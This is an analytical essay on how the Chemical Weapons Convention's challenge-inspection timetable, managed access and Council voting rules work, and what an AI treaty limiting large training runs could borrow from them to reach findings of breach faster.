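# Chemical Weapons Convention deadlines as a model for faster findings under an AI treaty

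## How the Chemical Weapons Convention moves from suspicion to a finding

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty whose members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty and has 193 member states, according to its home page, *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*.

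Any member of the Convention may demand an on-site inspection of any place in another member state. This is called a challenge inspection, and it runs on a timetable of hours and days. No state has ever demanded one, but people drafting agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the procedure because they face a similar problem. If one government suspects another of secretly training an AI system in breach of a treaty, someone has to get into the building, work out what happened there and decide whether it broke the treaty, preferably before the training ends. How much deadlines can help depends on which of these steps is slow.

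### Who does what at the OPCW

Under Article VIII of the Convention, *The Organization*, the OPCW has three organs:

- The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. The Director-General heads it, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.
- The Executive Council (the Council) is a body of 41 states that serve two-year terms. Each region holds a fixed number of seats, from five for Eastern Europe to ten for Western Europe and its associated states, and one seat rotates between Asia and Latin America.
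- The Conference of the States Parties is the meeting of all members, with one vote each. It elects the Council, appoints the Director-General and normally meets once a year.

The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 votes out of 41. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting no, and 14 states can block any decision. The Conference needs only two-thirds of the members present and voting, but it must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to get members to agree. If they still cannot agree, the Conference votes.

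Article VIII does not require the Council to seek consensus, but the Council usually does, as the OPCW acknowledges on its page about the *Executive Council*. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Ralf Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the Secretariat, traces the habit to the early years, when the Council inherited more than 60 unresolved issues and some important states, including Russia and Iran, had not yet joined. Outvoting members might have discouraged those states from joining. Seeking consensus meant that the Council delayed or avoided decisions whenever it could not get everyone to agree, which one observer called a "culture of deferral".

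The Conference must seek consensus but has only one day to do so, while the Council seeks it only by custom and can continue indefinitely. This is a bit perverse, because legal commentators whom Trapp cites explain the Council's voting rule by the need for quick decisions on suspected breaches.

### Five steps

A case can pass through five steps, with different people in charge and very different time limits.

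| Step | Who acts | What comes out of it | Time limit in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A member state, or sometimes the Secretariat | A question to the suspected state, or an inspection request | 10 days to answer a question |
| Access | The inspectors and the suspected state, unless the Council stops them | Inspectors on the site | Hours |
| Factual report | The inspectors and the Director-General | An account of what inspectors saw, measured and were refused | Days |
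| Finding | The Council | A decision that a breach has or has not occurred | None |
| Response | The Council, then the Conference | Demands, loss of rights, referral to the United Nations | None for the two bodies; the Council sets a date for the state |

**Suspicion.** Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state with doubts about another should, where possible, first ask it for clarification. The other state has 10 days to reply. The request can also go through the Council, which has 24 hours to forward it and another 24 to return the answer. If the answer is inadequate, the asking state may have the Council try again, and the Council may call on the Director-General to assemble a group of experts, which has no deadline. If the state still has doubts after 60 days, or sooner if it thinks the matter urgent, it may request a special session of the Conference. If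 a third of the members support the request, the session must normally open within 30 days.

These steps are optional, and a state may go straight to a challenge inspection. The Secretariat's inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and if they have a doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must tell the Council. But only a state can demand a challenge inspection. The first step is therefore up to states, which have allies and trade to consider, and no deadline starts until one of them acts.

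**Access.** The Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of receiving the request. Otherwise the inspected state must let the team in. Under a procedure called managed access, the state may negotiate limits on what the inspectors see, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Most of the hours in the timetable are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry, the airport or border post where it enters the country.

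Under Article IX, the inspectors' final report contains the facts they established and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they got. The assessment is important because a team kept out of a building for days may have few facts to report. The Director-General must promptly send the report to the Council and every member state, then pass on comments from the accusing state, the inspected state and any other member state.

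The Council must review the report as soon as it arrives. Article IX lists three matters for it to address: whether a breach occurred, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the accusing state abused its right to make the request. Both states may take part in the review. The article sets no deadline for the review and does not require a vote on whether a breach occurred.

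When the Council has doubts about a state's compliance, it can ask the state under Article VIII to fix the problem within a specified time. It can also bring the matter to the Conference with recommendations or, in grave and urgent cases, go directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If the state misses the Council's deadline, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty, as Article XII allows. Where a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures to the members. These measures do not include force, which Trapp notes remains a matter for the Security Council.

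Suspension therefore comes slowly even when enough states want it, because the accused state first gets time to comply. In Syria's case, the Council set out the measures it wanted in July 2020, and the Conference suspended Syria's rights nine months later, in April 2021. Syria lost its votes in both bodies, the right to stand for the Council and the right to hold office, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed the measures, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

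### Why a report is not a finding

In the table, a finding is a decision about a breach, made by a body of states rather than by inspectors. The treaty's text uses the phrase "factual findings" differently, for what inspectors establish on site.

The definition of a chemical weapon is part of the reason. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Inspectors can identify and measure the chemicals in a tank, but whether they amount to a breach depends on what the owner meant to do with them, so two governments can draw different conclusions from the same measurements.

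Trapp describes fact-finding as translating the legal question of whether a state broke the treaty into technical questions that samples, records and interviews can answer, then translating the answers back into a legal conclusion. This works when the technical questions bear directly on the legal one, the methods have known margins of error, and there are agreed criteria for what the results mean. The OPCW has put a lot of work into the methods, and has a network of accredited laboratories that must regularly pass its proficiency tests. Politics enters when the technical answers are translated back into a legal conclusion.

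The Convention doesn't make it entirely clear who decides whether a state has complied. Some negotiators insisted that each state would judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it, and Trapp finds the final text "relatively vague" on the point. He infers that the Council has this power from the voting rules and from its duty to review inspection reports. His inference seems right, but it doesn't show that the Council will use the power.

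In 2017 the OPCW's Executive Council made no finding against Syria, even though an investigation had blamed its government for a chemical attack. The UN Security Council had set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team's last report, of 26 October 2017, held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Executive Council took up the matter quickly, two weeks later, on 9 November. According to Trapp, the United States, Colombia, Estonia and Saudi Arabia sponsored a draft decision that held the Syrian government responsible and set out steps to remedy the breach. Iran and Russia sponsored another that questioned the investigation's results and integrity. The Executive Council agreed on neither, and the report of the Conference's next annual session did not mention the matter. A deadline might have forced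 a vote, but it could not have produced the 28 votes that either draft needed.

States also have more respectable reasons to avoid a finding. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations that members owed the OPCW were still missing, often because governments lacked the staff or laws to produce them, or didn't know they had to. The OPCW treated these as gaps in implementation and sent help, avoiding the term "non-compliance" to prevent ill feeling. That was surely sensible for late paperwork, but it is a poor way to handle a suspected weapons programme. Trapp distinguishes between the two kinds of case and says the second needs a swift response.

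A fast factual report is useful even without a finding. Every member receives it, and a government that finds it convincing can impose its own sanctions the next day. A report can also lead to further action. When the Secretariat's investigators formally blamed Syria for chemical attacks in 2020, the disarmament blog The Trench described the result as opening a process by which other members could hold Syria to account. But the lack of a finding still matters, because suspension under Article XII needs an earlier request from the Council, and a state that no international body has judged can keep calling the accusation one rival's opinion.

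The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, divides the work the same way. Its secretariat reports, and a board of 35 states decides, with no deadline. The secretariat reported breaches by Iran in 2003, and the board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no deadline for a finding either. It looks like the faster model because it sets deadlines for inspections.

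### What "prohibited AI training" would mean

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Computers run through a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Large runs take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten.

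A treaty could prohibit any training run that uses more than a set total of FLOP, whatever its purpose. Several draft agreements propose such compute limits, but as of December 2026 no AI treaty containing one is in force.

This rule is easier to apply than the ban on chemical weapons in one respect, since nobody has to judge what the owner intended. But the treaty would still have to settle whether further training of an existing model adds to the old total, and whether work split between several sites counts as one run. The number of operations is also only a stand-in for what the finished model can do, which is what people worry about, and better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

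How long a prohibited run takes depends on the hardware. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent: computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centres, or about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed in practice. The time to reach the limit is then 10²⁵ divided by the number of chips, by 990 trillion and by 0.4, which gives it in seconds:

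| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 292 days |
| 10,000 | about 29 days |
| 100,000 | about 3 days |

Under the Convention's slower route, a state asks its question through the Council, waits 60 days, and then gets a special session of the Conference 30 days later. By the time the session opens, 90 days have passed, and the cluster of 10,000 chips could have reached the limit three times, even if the suspicion arose on the day the training began.

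Delay also does more harm under an AI treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical stockpile that takes a year to find is usually still there, and inspectors can watch its destruction. Once an AI model is trained, its owner can copy its files to other machines and return the chips to lawful work. A finding made after that can still justify penalties, but it is too late to stop the training run.

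## The challenge inspection timetable and the Council's 12-hour blocking vote

The rules for a challenge inspection are in Article IX, paragraphs 8 to 25, and in Part X of the Verification Annex, the treaty's appendix on how inspections work. The OPCW publishes the full text. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which the State and Commerce Departments sponsor, has a paragraph-by-paragraph analysis. The analysis is a good guide to what American negotiators thought they had agreed to, though other governments may interpret the text differently.

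In the table, "arrival" means the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, and the limits apply to sites that the state has not declared to the OPCW.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the request | Director-General | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Stop the inspection, if at all | Council | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Tell the inspected state, and name the site | Director-General | At least 12 hours before arrival |
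| Reach the point of entry | Inspectors | "Minimum time possible" |
| Start recording vehicles that leave the site | Inspected state | 12 hours after arrival |
| Accept the requested perimeter or propose another | Inspected state | 24 hours after arrival |
| Bring the team to the site | Inspected state | 36 hours after arrival |
| Give access inside the perimeter | Inspected state | 108 hours after arrival |
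| Finish the inspection | Inspectors | 84 hours after access, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | Inspectors | 72 hours after returning to their office |
| Draft final report, for the inspected state to check | Secretariat | 20 days after the inspection ends |
| Final report | Inspectors | 30 days after the inspection ends |
| Review of the final report | Council | Starts "as soon as it is presented" |
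| Finding | Council | None |

If everyone uses all the time they have, the inspected state gives access 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, and the inspection lasts another 84 hours, for a total of 192 hours, or 8 days. The final report follows 30 days later, on day 38. The true total is slightly longer because the 84 hours exclude briefings, under the definitions in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and because this count leaves out the team's travel before arrival.

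These limits serve different purposes. The 12-, 24-, 36- and 108-hour limits stop the inspected state from stalling. The 84-hour limit protects that state from inspectors who might otherwise stay for weeks, and the 12 hours' notice is also for its benefit. An AI treaty that copied all the numbers would therefore include some that have nothing to do with faster findings.

### Before the team arrives

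The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind it, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. The Director-General immediately checks that the request is complete, helps to fix it if necessary, and starts preparing the inspection.

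The requesting state can withhold the site's location until the Director-General needs it for the 12-hour notice. According to the US analysis, the "all appropriate information" that the state must provide does not include sensitive intelligence. Otherwise, a government might choose not to request an inspection to avoid exposing a spy or a satellite's abilities.

The Convention sets no maximum time between a challenge inspection request and the team's arrival. In theory the gap could be as short as 12 hours if the Director-General gave notice immediately and the team was close enough, but in practice it depends on whether trained inspectors and an aircraft are available. Before making a request, a state may ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat could act on it immediately. If it could not, the Director-General only has to estimate when it could.

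The treaty deals with this mostly through arrangements that members make in advance. Under Part II of the annex, *General Rules of Verification*, members must:

- give designated inspectors multiple-entry visas that last at least two years;
- issue a standing clearance number for aircraft that the Secretariat owns or charters, and approve each flight plan at least three hours before the team's last departure;
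- choose points of entry so that inspectors can reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours.

A state can object to individual inspectors when no inspection is pending, but once it has notice of one, it may not try to remove anyone from the team. These procedural rules probably save more time than some of the deadlines. A 36-hour limit on getting to the site would do little to speed up an inspection if the inspectors were still waiting for visas in The Hague.

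The inspected state must get at least 12 hours' notice, but it may hear nothing until days after the request. The US analysis points out that a state on the Council, however, sees the request as soon as it arrives. It then knows that it is the target, even if it does not yet know which building the inspectors want to see. A large country that regularly holds a Council seat would usually have this advantage.

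### The blocking vote

Three-quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, though they may attend the meeting if they are members. Their absence from the vote does not lower the number needed, because the majority is of all the members rather than of those voting. This makes blocking harder when the two states hold seats:

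| Council seats held by the two states | Members who can vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members whose refusal to block is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

If both states are on the Council, nine other members can thus guarantee that the inspection goes ahead by not voting to block it. They don't even have to attend, so an ambassador who cannot get instructions from home within 12 hours helps the inspection as much as one who supports it.

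The Council may block a request only if it considers it frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Article IX does not define "frivolous" or "abusive". A request is within scope if it concerns a place under another member state's jurisdiction or control and its only purpose is to resolve questions about a possible breach. Weak evidence is not a ground for blocking a request, although Council members could presumably call a request with no evidence frivolous. The Council may also have to judge the request before it knows where the site is, because the Director-General need not tell it the location until 12 hours before the team arrives.

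The third ground could cause more trouble under an AI treaty, because a vague definition of prohibited training would let the suspected state's allies argue that the request was clearly outside the treaty. They would still need 31 votes to block the inspection, so the voting rule partly makes up for a poorly drafted definition.

The vote also adds no time to the process. Preparations start as soon as the request is in order, and the Council's deliberations may not delay them. If the Council cannot agree within the 12 hours, the team carries on. The US analysis describes the rule as a compromise between governments that feared abuse and those that wanted inspections to be automatic, and adds that the short period and large majority could make an inspection difficult to stop.

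The protection against abuse comes mainly after the inspection. If the Council's review of the final report shows that the requesting state abused its right, the Council must consider whether that state should pay some of the cost. That possibility would do little to deter a government that wants to harass a rival. Accepting this weak protection is sensible if inspecting a compliant state does less harm than letting a violator delay an inspection, and managed access is supposed to keep the harm to compliant states small.

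Nine Council members can be enough to get inspectors into a country, but it takes 28 to decide that the country broke the treaty. Article IX bars the accusing and accused states from the vote on blocking an inspection, but not from voting when the Council reviews the report, so an accused member could apparently vote on its own case.

### Negotiating the perimeter

When the team lands, it and the inspected state must first agree on the boundary of the site. The requesting state will already have drawn one, called the requested perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Otherwise, according to the US analysis, a state could force its way into a building by drawing the line along the walls.

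The inspected state has 24 hours to accept the line or propose an alternative perimeter. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested one, so the state can push the inspectors outwards but cannot cut a suspicious building out of the site. It should also stay close to the original. The annex offers three ways to show this, of which the state should meet at least two:

- the area is not significantly greater than the requested one;
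- the new line runs a short, uniform distance from the old one;
- part of the old line is visible from the new one.

The word "should" gives the inspected state a lot of discretion. Under the American reading, the state can ultimately draw the alternative perimeter wherever it likes, as long as the requested area is inside it.

If the two sides disagree about the perimeter, the inspected state must still bring the team to the alternative perimeter by hour 36. They can then negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the alternative becomes final. The state can therefore get the perimeter it prefers by waiting, but it gains fairly little, because it must in any case give access within the requested perimeter by hour 108, just as a 72-hour negotiation that began at hour 36 would end.

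The delay of four and a half days is meant to let the state protect secrets. It can find out what is on the site, consult its lawyers and military, and cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A state that is violating the convention can also use that time to hide evidence.

In the meantime, inspectors who have reached either the alternative or the final perimeter may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent, and point approved instruments inwards, within a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. This works reasonably well for chemical weapons, because production can leave traces that last for some time and drift over a fence, but inspectors could not learn from soil outside a data centre what the computers inside had been calculating.

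The limits are much shorter for most sites that a state has declared to the OPCW, such as weapons stores, destruction plants and factories that handle the more dangerous listed chemicals. Their boundaries are normally settled in advance. The state has 24 hours to bring the team there and three more for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan, so the inspectors get in by hour 27. For sites built mainly to develop chemical weapons, the state has 12 hours to negotiate access after the team reaches the perimeter, which puts the limit at hour 36.

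The US analysis explains the 27 hours by comparison with routine inspections. Adding the 12 hours' notice gives a total of 39 hours, which is no more warning than these sites get before a routine inspection. Anything longer would have given a state under suspicion more time to prepare than one that was not.

Declaring a site thus saves up to 81 hours, more than any other difference in the timetable. This seems one of the more useful things for an AI treaty to copy. If states had to register large data centres and agree their boundaries beforehand, nobody would need to spend three days negotiating the perimeter. Registration would not help with a secret data centre. The full 108 hours would apply there, which is longer than the roughly three days that 100,000 H100-equivalents took to reach the training limit in the earlier illustration.

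### Watching the exits

The obvious danger of a long wait is that someone loads the evidence onto a lorry. Part X deals with this through exit monitoring.

Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use equipment from the inspectors that detects chemical evidence. It can instead let some of the inspectors go ahead of the rest of the team to do the recording. A state with nothing to hide has a good reason to choose this, since its own logs will not convince anyone who already suspects it of lying.

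When the full team reaches the perimeter, it takes over monitoring the exits. The inspectors identify the exits, film them and keep their own logs. They can also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They may inspect departing vehicles, within limits that they negotiate with the state. If the state refuses full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has no connection with the suspected breach.

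This leaves large gaps. The state gets its notice at least 12 hours before the team lands and need not start recording until 12 hours after it lands, so nobody has to watch the gates for at least 24 hours. For up to another 24 hours, until the team reaches the site, the suspected state may be the only one watching. During that time it must record the traffic but need not stop or search it. The US analysis realistically describes the purpose as recording attempts to remove evidence and possibly discouraging them.

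Even after the inspectors take over the monitoring, they cannot search people, private passenger cars or anything entering the site. American negotiators insisted on a right to inspect "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles", so that inspectors could not demand to inspect every vehicle. The monitoring also must not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal work.

These gaps are probably tolerable for a chemical weapons plant, because tonnes of chemicals, reaction vessels and contaminated pipes are hard to move in a day, and a sudden convoy would look suspicious. An AI model is a set of files that someone could send over a network or carry past the inspectors on a few storage drives. An AI treaty would need to preserve computer records and control network connections from the moment of notice, which Part X does not do.

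### Managed access

Getting through the gate does not mean seeing everything. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it can negotiate over each place, each activity and each piece of information. It may, among other things:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data;
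- limit the analysis of samples to whether particular listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- have the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings to enter, instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

A state that uses its right to protect secrets during an inspection must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use this right to conceal a breach, but according to the US analysis, it does not have to explain why it invoked the right.

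The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and go further only as necessary. They may collect only facts relevant to the suspicion and must discard anything that proves irrelevant. They can interview staff, but under the general rules a representative of the state is present and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the question goes to the state in writing.

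Most of the time this takes comes out of the 84 hours. The period starts when the state gives access to the site and excludes only the briefings, so time spent arguing about a locked laboratory reduces the time left for inspecting. It can be extended only if the inspected state agrees. A government could therefore obstruct the inspection without openly refusing it by negotiating over access to every room.

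If a state covers everything at the site, the main remedy is the inspectors' final report, which assesses access and cooperation and will probably mention the covering. This may well influence other governments, but they still have to decide whether the state was hiding a weapon or an unrelated military secret, and faster access does not help with that.

The duty to give access also has a legal exception, which takes account of a state's constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. The United States wanted this because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In its analysis, the United States accepts that such constraints may sometimes "delay or restrict access" to private property, but says it would not breach the Convention if its courts' procedures forced it to limit what inspectors saw. Other members might dispute that the exception covers delay,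 because the 108-hour limit has no such exception. The issue would be more serious under an AI treaty, because private companies own many of the largest data centres.

Managed access would need the most rewriting for AI. Switching off the screens is a reasonable way to protect commercial secrets in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes. In a data centre, much of the evidence is on the computers, so inspectors who had to work with every machine logged off could count the chips and measure the electricity supply, but could hardly establish what the chips had been used for.

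### The reports

Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team must meet representatives of the state and the site to review its preliminary findings and clear up ambiguities. The inspectors then leave the country and must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. If the meeting and the travel take a day each, the report is due on about day 13 of the longest timetable. The Director-General promptly sends it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Council.

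The final report takes longer, partly to protect secrets. The inspected state must receive a draft within 20 days after the inspection, and can then identify confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons that it doesn't want to leave the Secretariat. It can also propose other changes, which the Secretariat must adopt "wherever possible". The Secretariat uses its own discretion in deciding this, so the state has no veto. The final report is due within 30 days after the inspection.

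The copy of Part X on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site is wrong about this last deadline because paragraph 61 is missing some words. The 30 days seem to run from "the further distribution and consideration" of the report, which makes no sense because nobody has submitted the report yet. In the OPCW's text and the Federation of American Scientists' online copy, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, they run from the completion of the inspection.

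Laboratory work has to fit into the same 30 days. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. If they send samples away, at least two designated laboratories must test them. The Secretariat must ensure that the testing is done quickly, though the Convention sets no separate deadline for it, and must include the results in the final report.

The final report describes the inspection only "in a general way". Detailed information about the suspected breach goes into an appendix that stays at the Secretariat under safeguards. A government deciding whether another broke the treaty may therefore have only a summary, which allies of the accused state can always call inconclusive.

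An AI treaty could probably save time between the preliminary report on day 13 and the final report on day 38. Laboratory tests and checks for secrets require some of those roughly 25 days, but a council could act on the preliminary report without waiting for the final one. Article IX already requires the OPCW's Council to keep the case under consideration throughout the inspection, and the Council needs only doubts about compliance to ask a state to correct a situation. It therefore seems free to act on a preliminary report, though nothing obliges it to.

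### No date for the finding

The Council must start reviewing the final report "as soon as it is presented," but the Convention sets no time limits after that, including for finishing the review.

States that want to comment on the report have no deadline either. The closest thing to a final deadline is the Council's duty to tell the next session of the Conference the outcome of its review. That session could be many months away, and the outcome need not be a finding.

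The Council's mandate is a more basic problem than the missing date. In the US analysis, the Council can discuss a suspected breach and seek remedies, but its duty to "address any concerns" about whether a breach occurred does not include formally deciding whether it did. During the negotiations, the United States wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while some developing countries wanted an international body to do so.

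Article IX lists "whether any non-compliance has occurred" among the matters for the Council, and it is hard to see how the Council could demand a remedy without some view on what went wrong. Trapp's conclusion that the Council has the power to decide whether a breach occurred is therefore more convincing than the view that it has no such power, which is stricter than the text requires. But if one of the most influential members holds that stricter view, a deadline alone would not produce a finding. That member could let the date pass and say that the Council had addressed its concerns. An AI treaty would have to state plainly that its council decides whether a breach occurred before setting a deadline for that decision.

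### Where the Convention does set a date for a decision

The negotiators knew how to write a deadline for the Council. Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers states that ask for help because someone has used chemical weapons against them, or because another state's prohibited activities threaten them. It works as follows:

1. The Director-General starts an investigation within 24 hours of the request.
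2. The investigation ends within 72 hours, with a report to the Council. If it needs more time, the Director-General sends an interim report and can extend the work by up to 72 hours, more than once if necessary.
3. The Council meets within 24 hours of receiving a report.
4. Within the following 24 hours, it decides by simple majority whether the Secretariat should provide further assistance.

Without extensions, a request for assistance takes at most 144 hours, or six days, to reach a Council decision. A challenge inspection can take longer than that just to reach its last day on site. If there is already sufficient proof of victims and the need is urgent, the Director-General can send emergency help without waiting for the Council.

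However, the decision under Article X is easier than a finding. The Council decides whether to send assistance such as protective equipment and antidotes, and can do so without saying who was responsible. A simple majority is enough, which means at most 21 votes instead of 28. A failed vote also has a clear result, because the Secretariat then sends no further assistance.

The 12-hour blocking vote also has a default outcome, since the inspection goes ahead if members cannot agree. A deadline for a finding would need a similar default, or it could pass without any result. If the Council had not reached 28 votes by the last day, the treaty could clear the state by default, which would reward its friends for stalling. It could find the state guilty by default, which few governments would accept in advance. Or it could send the case to another body.

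The Convention's separate procedure for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons is in Part XI of the annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. It is looser than a challenge inspection in some ways and stricter in others:

| | Challenge inspection | Alleged use | Assistance under Article X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Team leaves as soon as possible | Team leaves at the earliest opportunity; the Director-General must explain any delay beyond 24 hours | Investigation starts within 24 hours |
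| Length | 84 hours on site, unless the inspected state agrees to more | No fixed limit | 72 hours, with possible extensions |
| First report | 72 hours after the team's return | 24 hours after entering the country | At the end of the first 72 hours |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection ends | 30 days after the team's return | When the investigation ends |
| Council's decision | No date | No date | Within 48 hours of receiving a report |

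In an investigation of alleged use, the team's first report is only a situation report to the Director-General, in which it notes any urgent need for help. A preliminary report is due 72 hours after the team returns, as in a challenge inspection, but it goes to every member instead of just the Council and the two states involved. Part XI gives the inspected state no right to see a draft of the final report.

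Inspectors have a right of access to any area that the attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They must consult the state, but they do not have to negotiate a perimeter. They can interview victims, witnesses and medical staff. If they cannot reach an area safely, the inspection continues until they can. This is reasonable in a war, but the 30 days for the final report start only when the inspectors come home, so the deadline does not limit the length of the inspection and may not start for a very long time.

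One modest rule in Part XI would suit an AI treaty. If no inspection team has left within 24 hours of a request, the Director-General must tell the Council and the states concerned why. The rule allows for unavoidable delays but keeps requests from being ignored. An AI treaty's council could have the same duty when a finding is delayed, and publish its reasons every week or two until it decided. This would not change any votes, but it would show which governments were delaying the decision.

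Adding a deadline for findings to the Chemical Weapons Convention would be very hard. Members can change most technical details in the annexes through a simplified procedure, but Article XV excludes Part X from it, and the Council's duty to review reports is in the main text. Changing either takes a formal amendment, which fails if a single state votes against it. Perhaps the Council could more easily set a deadline for holding a vote in its rules of procedure, which need the Conference's approval, or the Conference could set one in guidelines to the Council. Neither the rules nor the guidelines could lower the number of votes needed for a finding.

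## Voting to block or voting to approve: the 1992 bargain and the nuclear test-ban treaty

Governments argued about challenge inspections for eight years before agreeing that, under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes within 12 hours to block it. Four years later, they chose the opposite rule for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under that treaty, an inspection needs the votes of enough council members to go ahead. An AI treaty would have to choose one of these rules or combine them.

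### "Anytime, anywhere", with a filter

The chemical weapons talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a United Nations guide to the negotiations (Bernauer, 1990), the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by 1979 that one state could ask to inspect another, but the Soviet Union thought the other state should be free to refuse.

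In April 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty with no such freedom for government and military sites. Any member could request an inspection at any time, and the other state would get 48 hours' notice. The White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), the secret directive behind the draft, said the purpose was to deter violators by raising their risk of exposure. It also ordered work on protecting sensitive American sites from short-notice inspections, so officials evidently saw early on that the demand could hurt the United States too.

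Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless*, an assessment of the Convention's first two years, that the proposal "truly shocked" other governments. Until then, the superpowers had checked on each other with satellites and spies, and they did not begin routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

Despite the word "anywhere," the draft let states refuse inspections of private sites because the US Constitution limits searches. This would have left countries with state-owned chemical industries more open to inspection than the United States. In 1986 the Americans extended the stricter rule for state-owned sites to companies that supplied a government. The Soviet Union wanted every private plant covered, including American-owned plants abroad.

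The draft also gave a panel of five states the power to decide whether a requested inspection took place. The panel would consist of the United States, the Soviet Union, one more country from each of their blocs, and one non-aligned country. Bernauer reports that delegations from every bloc objected because they thought every treaty member should be able to start an inspection and expected the panel to vote on political grounds. Because each bloc would have had two votes, the non-aligned country would often have had to settle a dispute between the superpowers by itself. By September 1989 the head of the American delegation had admitted that the panel had little support.

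The government best known for demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere" also wanted an approval vote, but most other governments refused.

### Who has the last word?

In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise on access that would let a state, in exceptional cases, offer alternatives to full access, such as partial entry, photographs, or samples from around the site. The United States preferred managed access, which lets the inspectors in. British experience later supported the American preference. In Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, a British official reports that trial inspections at government sites showed that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

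In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up the right of refusal and accepted mandatory inspections of all facilities. After that, the argument was mostly about abuse. A state might demand an inspection to embarrass a rival or to spy on it. Negotiators considered several remedies besides the American panel:

- The Soviet Union suggested that states should compensate the victims of abusive requests.
- States that abused the right could lose their other rights under the treaty.
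- Each state could have a quota of inspections that it could request and another that it had to accept.

Inspection quotas had failed before, in negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to Daley's essay on AI verification, *Proving the Negative* (2026). Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that states signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

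The British idea raised a further problem. The draft gave the accusing state and the accused state 24 hours to agree on alternatives to full access, but nobody had settled what would happen if they failed. Bernauer calls this the "last word" problem and records three answers:

- Most Western and socialist states wanted the inspection to go ahead with full access.
- China and India showed some support for letting the inspectors decide.
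- Some non-aligned states, including Pakistan, wanted to send the dispute to the Executive Council.

Those who favoured the first two answers feared that the Council would delay or decide on political grounds, and the later record in Syria's case suggests that this fear was reasonable.

### The American retreat and the final text

In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush called for a finished treaty by mid-1992. To help, he gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and the plan to keep a small stockpile until every state with such weapons had joined. But his government became more cautious about challenge inspections, and on 15 July it made a new proposal, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia.

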